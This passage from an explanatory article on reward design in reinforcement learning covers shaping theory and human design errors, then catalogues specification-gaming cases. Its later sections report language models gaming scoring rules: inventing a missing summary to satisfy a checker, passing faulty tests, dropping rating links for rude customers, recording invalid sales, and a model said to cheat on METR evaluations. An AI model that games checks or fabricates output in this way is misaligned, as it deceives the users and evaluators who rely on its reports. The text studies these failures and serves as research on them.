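The square root of the total can't be split into separate rewards for each step. A step that earns 5 raises it by 2.24 if the system has earned nothing, but only by 1 if it has already earned 4, since √9 − √4 = 1. Skalse and Abate proved that this holds for every curve of this kind when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus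 a constant. A designer who knows exactly which runs are possible can sometimes find a reward that works, but it may fail in a different environment.

This seems to contradict Silver and colleagues, who list attitudes to risk among the things a scalar reward can represent. The disagreement is about memory. In their definition, the environment that issues the reward can respond to everything that has happened, so it can give a reward at each step equal to the change in the square root.

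Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does. One example is telling a robot that it should always be able to return to its starting point. The robot never has to go back, so the record of its movements may not show whether it obeyed. In a known building, the designer can list every place with no way back and attach a penalty to each, but the list becomes wrong if someone installs a door that locks itself. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can match a modal task in any one environment, but that no ordinary reward matches it in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what the system could do. Modal tasks are useful when a simulation is imperfect, because a robot that avoids places from which it could quickly get into danger has a margin for error.

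### How far ahead the objective looks

Even when a goal fits the step-by-step form, the discount factor can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step, or can stop for a ten-step overhaul and receive 2 per step from then on. With discount factor γ, the return is 1/(1 − γ) without the overhaul and 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) with it. At γ = 0.9 these are 10 and about 7, so the machine should keep running. At γ = 0.95 they are 20 and about 24, so it should stop for the overhaul. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.933. If the overhaul takes 100 steps, stopping is better only if γ is above 0.993.

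The discount factor can also be expressed as a half-life. A reward loses half its weight after about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. Because the half-life is counted in steps, a robot that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99 gives half weight to a reward about 7 seconds away. If an engineer makes the controller faster without changing γ, the half-life in seconds gets shorter. Discounting can also leave distant harms with almost no weight. A loss of 1,000 that comes 100 steps later counts as 366 at γ = 0.99, but as less than 0.03 at γ = 0.9, so the system would accept it for a gain of 1 now. In medicine, the choice of γ determines how much a harm years away counts against relief today.

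A discount factor of 0.9 ranks policies exactly as if there were no discounting but every step had a 10% chance of ending the run. The number therefore has a natural meaning when such a risk exists, but otherwise the designer is adding a preference for earlier rewards that may have nothing to do with the intended goal.

A fixed discount factor can't capture every reasonable preference about time. Bowling and colleagues let the factor vary from step to step. A factor of 0 marks the end of a task, after which nothing counts, and a factor of 1 leaves later rewards at full weight. Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. The machine would then choose the overhaul even if it took a million steps, because a finite loss doesn't change that average. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) note that average reward is harder to compute than discounted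 reward, and suggest that the field chose its standard form partly because it is easy to calculate with.

### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to add memory to the state. The journal task becomes easy to express if the state includes the language of the first entry, because the system can then earn 1 for a second entry in the same language. For the square-root goal, the state needs to include a running total of past rewards. Abel and Ho describe 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that uses a similar total to allow goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

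Every extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of situations, so 20 of them can turn one situation into about a million, and a table-based learner has to learn about each one separately. Remembering the full history creates even more situations, since ten possible observations at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ histories. For a language model, the text so far is already part of the situation, so a grader that reads the finished journal can reward either language used consistently, though a reward that comes only at the end makes credit assignment harder.

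Another repair keeps the scores separate and sets a limit on one of them, as the drone operator did. This requires specialised algorithms, which exist, and someone has to choose the limit. Designers usually limit the average, which can permit behaviour they didn't intend. A drone that alternates between fast days and grounded days averages 5 parcels and one complaint a day, which beats the quiet plan. But it draws two complaints on each fast day, which breaks the limit if the operator meant at most one complaint on any given day.

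Limits can also express the journal task without any memory. One score gives +1 for an English first entry and −1 for an English second entry, and another score does the reverse. Two entries in the same language score 0 on both, while a mixed pair scores −1 on one of them, so the designer requires both scores to be at least 0. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (policies that involve no chance), some set of scores can pick it out. The same gap reappears when policies can involve chance. If a system tosses a coin to decide which entry will be in French, it always produces a mixed pair, but it meets the limits because its average on both scores is 0.

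A designer can also rank the goals in strict order, so that safety always comes before speed. This is called a lexicographic order, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes a set of axioms for it. The drawback is that speed matters only when two policies are exactly equally safe. If one is safer by a billionth, it ranks higher no matter how slow it is.

Logical specifications replace the score with a statement that is either true or false of a run. Linear temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so the journal instruction becomes "always English or always French". It covers only what actually happens, so the instruction to keep a way back open needs a richer logic that also describes possible futures. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares what 17 ways of stating objectives can express,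 including linear temporal logic.

A true-or-false verdict also makes rewards rare again, because a near miss counts as a failure. The designer still has to supply a reliable test for each term, such as whether an entry is in English. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, a system told to file a report eventually can put it off every day without having broken the rule by any given day.

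## How designers write reward functions, and where they go wrong

A reward for success alone, such as AlphaZero's +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, matches the goal, but systems learn slowly from it. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it is zero almost everywhere. Designers therefore usually make it dense through reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress, such as getting a metre closer to a target. The training procedure counts these added rewards in the return along with the reward for success, so if a system can collect enough of them without succeeding, the highest-scoring policy is one that never succeeds.

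### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target, and rewarded it for moving closer. The program learned to ride in circles, which earned reward indefinitely without completing the task (recounted in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2026).

For example, suppose a rider starts 100 metres from the target and earns 1 point for each metre towards it, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 100 points. Riding 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 points per lap, so 11 laps earn 110 points, more than reaching the target does.

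*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives a smaller version on a grid, where a step towards the goal earns 1, any other step earns 0, and reaching the goal ends the run. An agent one step from the goal earns a total of 1 by entering it. If it instead steps away and back forever, it earns a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ²), which is about 4.7 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Entering the goal earns more only if γ is below 0.618, far lower than designers normally choose.

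Knox also considers the reverse, with 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other. Pacing back and forth now lowers the total reward, which removes the incentive to loop. However, the designer has to know the route. If someone moves the goal, or the designer was wrong about the route, the reward penalises correct steps. The usual reward for mazes, −1 for every step until the goal, doesn't require this knowledge.

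### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers can reward progress safely if they also charge for losing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form this has to take. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which gives a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the target. Whenever the system goes from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

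γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary one. This addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

The proof is a matter of adding up. Over a whole run that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. Every later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the state in which the run ends. That term is zero if the designer gives end states a potential of 0, and it approaches zero in a task that never ends. Every policy's return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀). All the policies start in the same state, so this change is the same for each and their ranking stays the same.

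Take a robot three steps from its target, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of minus the distance:

| Route | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3 |
| One step away first, then to the target | −0.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3 |
| Standing still forever | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, … | 3 |

Taking the detour or standing still gains no overall advantage from the extra reward, although standing still earns a little of it at every step. The three routes differ only in their ordinary reward. The extra reward still helps during training because it indicates after one step whether the robot went the right way.

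Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward except multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that don't have this form. In the bicycle example, the fix is to subtract as much reward for each metre moved away as is added for each metre moved closer, with a small adjustment for discounting.

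The ideal potential is the value of each state, meaning the return the best policy would get from there. In a task without chance, the best actions then earn 0 and all others earn less, so the system never needs to look more than one step ahead. A designer who knew all these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough guess. A poor guess can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

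Knox says people often overlook the guarantee's conditions. If a run stops at a time limit and the final state has a potential other than 0, the last term stays in the sum and the system gains from being in a high-potential state at that moment. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a search that stops early may not find. Knox adds that shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting a value-learning system with better estimates in its table. This is close to Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge of how to succeed in the system's starting point rather than in the reward.

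### A small reward for a means

Progress rewards without this structure can do more damage than their size suggests. Marklund and colleagues built an example with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal (a means to something else) with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal (which people value for itself) with a large reward M. The system can move or stay, and it is meant to maximize its average reward per step over an endless run.

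In the equations that Marklund and colleagues use in their proofs, the system moves from the common state to the means with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. From the means, it always moves to the terminal goal, and then always back to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A system that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at the means and one at the terminal goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 in 102 steps, or 0.186 a step. Suppose the designer now gives the means a reward of 1, a twentieth of M, to encourage the system to pass through it:

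| Policy | True average reward | Average when the means earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |

Staying at the means scores almost five times as high as the intended behaviour under the designer's reward, but its true average is −1, the lowest that any policy can get. An added reward smaller than 1 can also trap the system. If the means earns x, staying scores higher whenever x is greater than (x + 20)/102. This is true of any x above 0.198, so a reward worth 1% of the terminal goal is enough.

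Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing a state's reward with its value. The means has a lower reward than the common state but a much higher value (18.6 higher with these numbers), because a reward of 20 is only a step away. They prove that if the designer's reward includes any fixed share of value, however small, the best policy under it stays at the means forever once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, a blend of 93% true reward and 7% value is enough to cause this.

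A potential gives the same encouragement to enter the means without rewarding the system for staying there. If the means has a potential of 1, the other two states have 0, and there is no discounting, the system gains an extra 1 on entering the means and loses 1 on leaving it. Staying there still averages −1, and always moving still averages 0.186.

Two features make an environment vulnerable. The states with high reward are ones the system can't revisit often, and some state with low reward but high value is easy to occupy again and again. Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exposure therapy asks a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and then for longer and longer. A cured patient leaves, so a cure can earn reward only once, but a short abstention can earn it every session. The highest-scoring policy might ask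 for short abstentions indefinitely. (In their version the reward comes from human choices between transcripts, and learning from choices mixes up means and ends in the same way.)

The proof covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their exact definition of blending to be too strict for real rewards. Still, the example shows that a nearly right reward does not always produce nearly right behaviour.

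### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Designers usually write reward functions by trial and error and seldom check them against theorems. They write a reward, train a system with it, look at the result and adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function this way.

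To see what this process produces, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is for the agent to be fed, meaning not hungry, on as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

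Participants could have used a faithful reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm available to them could learn from it, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards anyway.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when food and water were as far apart as possible, so 53% of participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

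One participant judged being neither hungry nor thirsty to be the best state and gave it a reward of 1.0, and judged being both to be the worst and gave it −1.0. The participant also thought being hungry but not thirsty was better than being thirsty but not hungry, so the first got 0.3 and the second −0.35. Each judgement sounds reasonable, but the agent earns the most reward by standing at the water and drinking forever.

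A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout of this participant's grid, the food is nine steps from the water. If all goes well, the agent earns 0.3 on each of nine steps to the food, then 1.0 on each of about ten steps of eating until it becomes thirsty, and then loses 1.0 on each of nine steps back. That makes 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. Standing at the water earns 0.3 a step. (The real figure for the trip is worse, since the agent often becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.)

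Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants had the same habit of scoring each state by how good it seemed at that moment. The algorithm adds up the scores over time, so the agent's behavior depends on how long it can stay in a state and how much reward it gives up to reach a better one. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation. Even a participant who knew about the problem could write a faulty reward function. One said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but one of their own reward functions gave that state 0.5 and failed when the food was far away.

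The second problem was overfitting, which here means tuning a reward to suit one algorithm or one group of settings. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One had tried a reward that scored about 138,000 on the true measure with a standard algorithm, but submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. However, the test for overfitting counted anyone whose earlier reward clearly beat the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms, so it could include people who simply chose badly.

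The computer experiments give firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect in most comparisons. When researchers compare two algorithms using a reward tuned for one of them, the result may depend more on the tuning than on the algorithms.

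These results come from one small grid world, and most of the 30 participants were students, including seven undergraduates. The standard was also strict, since a reward had to work in every layout to count as correct. But real tasks have more states and usually lack an exact measure of success to compare the reward with, so there is little reason to expect designers to do better on them.

### Seven of nine rewards favour the crash

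Published reward functions contain the same kind of error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 paper by Knox and four colleagues, reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. The team reconstructed the full reward function for 10 of them, mostly by writing to their authors, because 9 of the 10 papers left out necessary details.

The audit's main test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Staying parked is clearly better, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return. In Knox's illustration, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while the parked car earns 0. One 2019 reward function gave up to 1 per step for speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at full speed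 offset a crash.

Even a reward that ranks these drives correctly can set the wrong level of acceptable risk. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so driving scores better than staying parked. The two options are equal at one crash in six trips. To move the break-even point to one crash in a million, the penalty would have to be about 10 million. Knox warns that clipping, which some training methods use to keep rewards within a fixed range, can then undo the effect of such a large penalty. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision worth −1,000,000 counts as −1, and an arrival worth +1 is enough to offset it.

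Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, rewarding behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and his colleagues studied eight of the 13 in full. Two of the eight acknowledged the shaping, one mentioned that it could do harm, and none used a recognised method for making it safe.

The audit examined what the rewards favour but didn't test what trained cars did. A system that never learned to drive far might not have found the advantage of crashing halfway. Knox recommends first writing a reward for outcomes, with no shaping, then adding any shaping as a separate function. The designer can then plot the return with and without shaping during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the unshaped return falls, the shaping has begun to make the policy worse at the task.

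### Goals from people who aren't experts

Stating a goal and leaving the rest to the machine might be easier for people than choosing numbers. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with members of the public. Participants watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, stacking blocks or driving a passenger, then described the task as both a goal and a reward. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true. An objective counted as correct if a system pursuing it would behave as in the video.

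In the main study, 15 people wrote 45 goals and 45 rewards, and got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong. The most common mistake in the goals was to include an intermediate step. For example, a participant would list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the whole goal impossible to achieve. Participants again confused means with ends, but this did less harm in a reward, where points for holding the suitcase could add to the total.

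Most of the difference in error rates disappeared in two smaller follow-ups. When the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, the error rates fell to 27% for goals and 33% for rewards, though only five people took part. When participants gave points only for facts and not for actions, both rates were 33%. People still found goals easier to write, and in the main study a goal took them 82 seconds and a reward 149.

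The tasks favoured rewards because they involved no chance and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops. Rewarding an intermediate step therefore couldn't produce a bicycle that circles forever to collect points. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary for reasons like these. The study provides stronger evidence that people have trouble stating goals than that they write rewards well.

### Rewards written by machines

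Computers can also design reward functions. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto compared rewards for Hungry Thirsty by how well agents learned from them. Booth and colleagues report that the best reward for a version of the task with no time limit gave 1.0 for being fed but thirsty and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. A person scoring states by how good they seem would give the higher score to being fed and not thirsty.

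Language models have since made it possible to search reward functions written as code. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a language model the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model writes several candidate reward functions, and Eureka trains a policy with each. It then measures how well each policy does the task and gives the results to the model, which writes a new batch. Its developers reported that its rewards beat those of human experts on most of the 29 simulated tasks they tried. In a 2024 successor, DrEureka, the model also chooses how widely to vary the simulation's physics, so that the trained policy will work on a real robot.

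Automated reward search does trial-and-error design faster than any person could. It avoids the habit of scoring each step separately, because it keeps a candidate reward only if the trained policy does well over whole runs. However, people still have to supply the measure of success used to select candidates. If that measure has a loophole, the search favours rewards that train policies to exploit it. People now have to specify the measure instead of the reward, which helps in tasks such as walking, where distance covered is easy to record, but helps much less in tasks where nobody can say exactly what success is.

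Automating reward design doesn't remove overfitting either. Booth and colleagues point out that automated methods usually find a reward first, then hold it fixed while tuning everything else. Since the best reward depends on the algorithm and its settings, they suggest searching for all three together.

### A penalty for hiding the dirt

When a designer knows exactly how a reward goes wrong, a penalty can correct it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a case where the designer knows the fault in advance. A cleaning robot on a 25-cell grid can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The designer wants four units of dirt in the bin, but the reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot also receives a potential-based reward for approaching dirt and the bin, which shouldn't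 change the best policy, according to a theorem by Ng and colleagues.

After 500 practice runs of 40 steps each, the trained robot had covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Its sensor reading was 23 out of a possible 24. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still carrying a unit when time ran out. The robot trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, with the same sensor reading.

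The penalty fits the fault exactly. A covered unit raises the sensor reading by 1 and adds 1 to the count of offences. A unit that the robot picks up and never delivers does the same. A delivered unit raises the reading by 1 and adds no offence. Whatever the robot does,

rise in sensor reading = deliveries + offences

so subtracting the offences from the rise gives the number of deliveries. Osei also derives a guarantee from this. If a hard limit allows at most K offences per run, the number of deliveries is at least the rise in the reading minus K. The experiments used the penalty and didn't test such a limit.

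The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The second robot also had 800 practice runs, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the unrepaired one. The comparison also used only one layout. Osei writes that the repaired robot delivered all the dirt it picked up, but the reported figures include one offence and no covering, so it must have ended the run still carrying a unit. If both robots started from the same layout, their readings also can't both have ended at 23 after the reported rises of 2 for the first and 3 for the second.

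The penalty supplied the missing information in another form, although Osei stresses that the robot never received the true reward. Anyone who can count the offences can subtract them from the sensor reading to get the true reward. The penalty required a second check that could tell a rug from a clean floor, which the original sensor could not do, and a complete list of the ways to fool the sensor. On this grid there were two, and Osei had built both in.

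## What the search finds when the objective is slightly wrong

Unlike Osei, most designers learn of a fault only when the trained system's behaviour shows that the search has exploited it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 such cases from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 episodes of surprising behaviour, some welcome and some not, including 16 new first-hand accounts by researchers.

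### Rewards that never run out

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race ahead of the other boats. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean racing well, but the score includes points for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat went to an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, and it still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

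A boat that follows the course can collect only a limited number of points before the race ends, but one that stays in the lagoon can keep collecting them for as long as the run lasts. Likewise, the bicycle that rode in circles could keep earning reward, while one that reached its destination could not. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat case as badly designed reward shaping. Neither collection reports a fix. A reward for finishing position would have matched the goal but would have been sparse.

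The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, had a similar fault. Its designers wanted a team of units, each with its own learned policy, to cooperate and defeat an enemy army quickly. They rewarded the team for the hit points and shield points that enemy units lost. But units of the Protoss, one of the game's factions, regain their shields over time, so the trained teams held back from killing them, let the shields recover and attacked again.

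Suppose an enemy unit has 100 hit points and 100 shield points. Killing it immediately earns the team 200 points, but letting its shield recover fully three times first earns 500. Dharna and colleagues mention a later patch but don't describe it. The fix for the bicycle should also work here, by subtracting a point for every shield point an enemy regains.

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by carrying an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. A reward given only for winning is too sparse to learn from, so researchers usually train on the game score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Going deeper would also have earned points, but probably with a greater risk of dying and earning no more. Dharna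 and colleagues report no fix for this case.

### Measures of something else

A programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it makes any progress. He wanted it to explore the map, so he rewarded it for seeing new things. The program stored shrunken images of past screens. Whenever the current screen differed from all of them by more than a set threshold, the program rewarded the agent and added the screen to the store.

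At first this worked, and the agent quickly left the starting room. It then stayed in a part of the first town that had animated water, flowers and people walking about. Each of these moved independently, so they kept producing screens that the program had not stored. To illustrate with invented figures, 8 frames of water, 4 of flowers and three people who could each stand in 10 places would produce 32,000 different screens from a single view.

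Whidden raised the threshold so that the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The repair worked because the cause was obvious and the animations changed the screen less than new places did. If the threshold were too high, the agent would also get no reward for real discoveries, such as a room that looked much like an earlier one. Dharna and colleagues note that an agent given a description of the scene, such as "flowers present", could not have exploited the animation, but might have found another source of endless novelty in the descriptions.

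In a 2017 DeepMind experiment, a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down. If the two blocks are the same height, flipping the red one raises its bottom face as high as stacking it would, so the arm earned the full reward without the harder task of lifting and placing it.

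Krakovna and colleagues propose a fuller specification, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. They give no result for it, and they warn that a designer can easily leave out one of these conditions. People who see a stacked block take all of them for granted. If people judge the result instead, the difficulty is that they can judge only what they see. One robot hand fooled its human judges by hovering between the camera and the object.

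A test can also fail in a situation its designer didn't think of. One NetHack task asks the agent to find a character called the Oracle, somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The program counted a success when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded in 40% of its runs, an unprecedented rate. When they looked at the runs, they found that it had stayed on the first level, hunting for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one made the agent hallucinate, and the game then displayed each nearby monster as a different random creature at every step. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. Checking the creature's true identity in the game's memory would presumably close this loophole.

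### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Some rewards describe the goal well enough but leave out a limit that people would observe without being told. In a hide-and-seek experiment published in 2020, Baker and colleagues trained two teams in a physics simulation with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. But the first version of the playground had no edges, and the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers.

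The researchers put walls round the playground and added a penalty for going outside it. The running stopped, and the teams developed the kind of strategy the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over the barriers. With further training, the agents found new gaps in the simulated physics to exploit. Seekers climbed on top of boxes and "surfed" them across the playground, because the simulation let an agent apply force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

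In an early experiment with the StarCraft benchmark, rewards were rising, and the team thought its policies were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the units were leaving the area where the learned policies controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought fairly well. The researchers changed the boundary rules so that the built-in program could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the researchers had instead added a penalty for leaving the area, this would have counted as a fault in the reward. Whether a failure is classed as a bad reward or a badly limited environment therefore depends partly on which one the designer chooses to repair.

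The same thing can happen with real equipment. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic coils to confine a very hot gas called plasma. The goal was to keep the plasma stable, and the controller did so for two seconds, which had seemed impossible to some of the physicists. But it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and this put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to run that controller again in case something broke. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain. With the coils unavailable, nobody had to decide how much the reward should penalize straining the machine.

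### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, which players learn to make on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players watching thought the person placing the stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals have since adopted ideas from its play.

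Trial-and-error search produced both this move and the overturned Lego block, and each was an unexpected way to score well that an expert would have dismissed or never considered. They differ in how well the objective matched the goal. The rules of Go define a win exactly, so whatever wins is what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell a welcome solution from an unwelcome one. A designer who rejects strange behaviour to prevent specification gaming will therefore reject discoveries too.

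A designer can't find every fault by reading the reward function alone. A reward for damage is harmless against enemies that can't recover, because the total damage available is fixed, but it fails against the Protoss, whose shields regenerate. Points for hitting targets could be a good guide to progress on a course where each target appears once, but the targets in CoastRunners reappear. Dharna and colleagues conclude from CoastRunners that a reward has to be analysed together with the whole environment, and suggest that with a slightly different layout the boat would probably not have learned to circle. A reward that has worked for years can therefore fail after a change to a part of the environment that isn't in the reward function.

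Collections of cases show that this failure occurs under many kinds of search, in physical machines as well as in games, but they cannot show how often. People report a failure because it surprised them, and nobody has counted the training runs in which the objective worked, or those in which a system exploited a fault that no one noticed. Sixty cases would be alarming if they came from a hundred runs but not if they came from a million, and the lists are consistent with either. Estimating a rate requires a known number of attempts, and researchers have recently begun to measure such rates in language models.

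### Language models and the scoring rule

A language model can exploit the scoring rule of a task it has never trained on, whereas the boat needed long training to find its lagoon. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted a set of small grid tasks into text. Each task has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden one that measures what the designers care about. Without practice, leading models scored well on the observed reward and badly on the hidden one in several tasks. In one task, a model did well on the hidden reward only because it had misunderstood the environment.

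Further reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before trying the safe one, much as Jueng's system settled on the pit worth 5.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested leading models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but the developers or users did not intend it. In the data-entry setting, a model must summarise three articles, one of which is an empty file. A script later checks that there are three answers of 200 to 500 characters each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and made up a summary of the missing article.

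Two coding settings, one with easy problems and one with hard ones, include a test that expects a wrong output, so a correct program can't pass every test. A model games the objective if its program passes them all anyway. In the customer-service setting, the model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work. Its gaming rate is how much more often it leaves out the link for rude customers than for friendly ones. If it omitted the link in 30% of conversations with rude customers and 10% of those with friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 20%. An email setting uses a similar comparison to detect whether a model hides a message that recommends a rival assistant. The two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for a wrong answer or for a misaligned action.

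Every leading model sometimes gamed the objective in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training used code. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to game it. The researchers had no access to the leading models' training runs, so they could not tell how much of those models' gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from general habits of reasoning.

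The sales setting shows how hard it is to define gaming fairly. The model needs $45,000 of sales by the end of the day to reach its quota, and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000. It can reach the quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's sale or one that the customer's chief executive has yet to approve. But the standard instructions call the quota the "top priority" and only tell the model to "avoid" discounts above 10%, so a model that records a sale with a 21% discount might be following them. When the researchers told models outright not to record invalid sales, the rate of gaming fell almost to zero, which suggests the wording caused some of it.

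Explicit warnings helped less with the coding tasks, where models still passed the faulty test fairly often. They also require the designer to know the exploit in advance, which is seldom possible outside an experiment. Allowing models to skip an impossible task brought the rate of invented summaries below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate was 7%.

### Eleven hours or 270

Specification gaming also distorts measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks and recording how long each takes a skilled person. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there are over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

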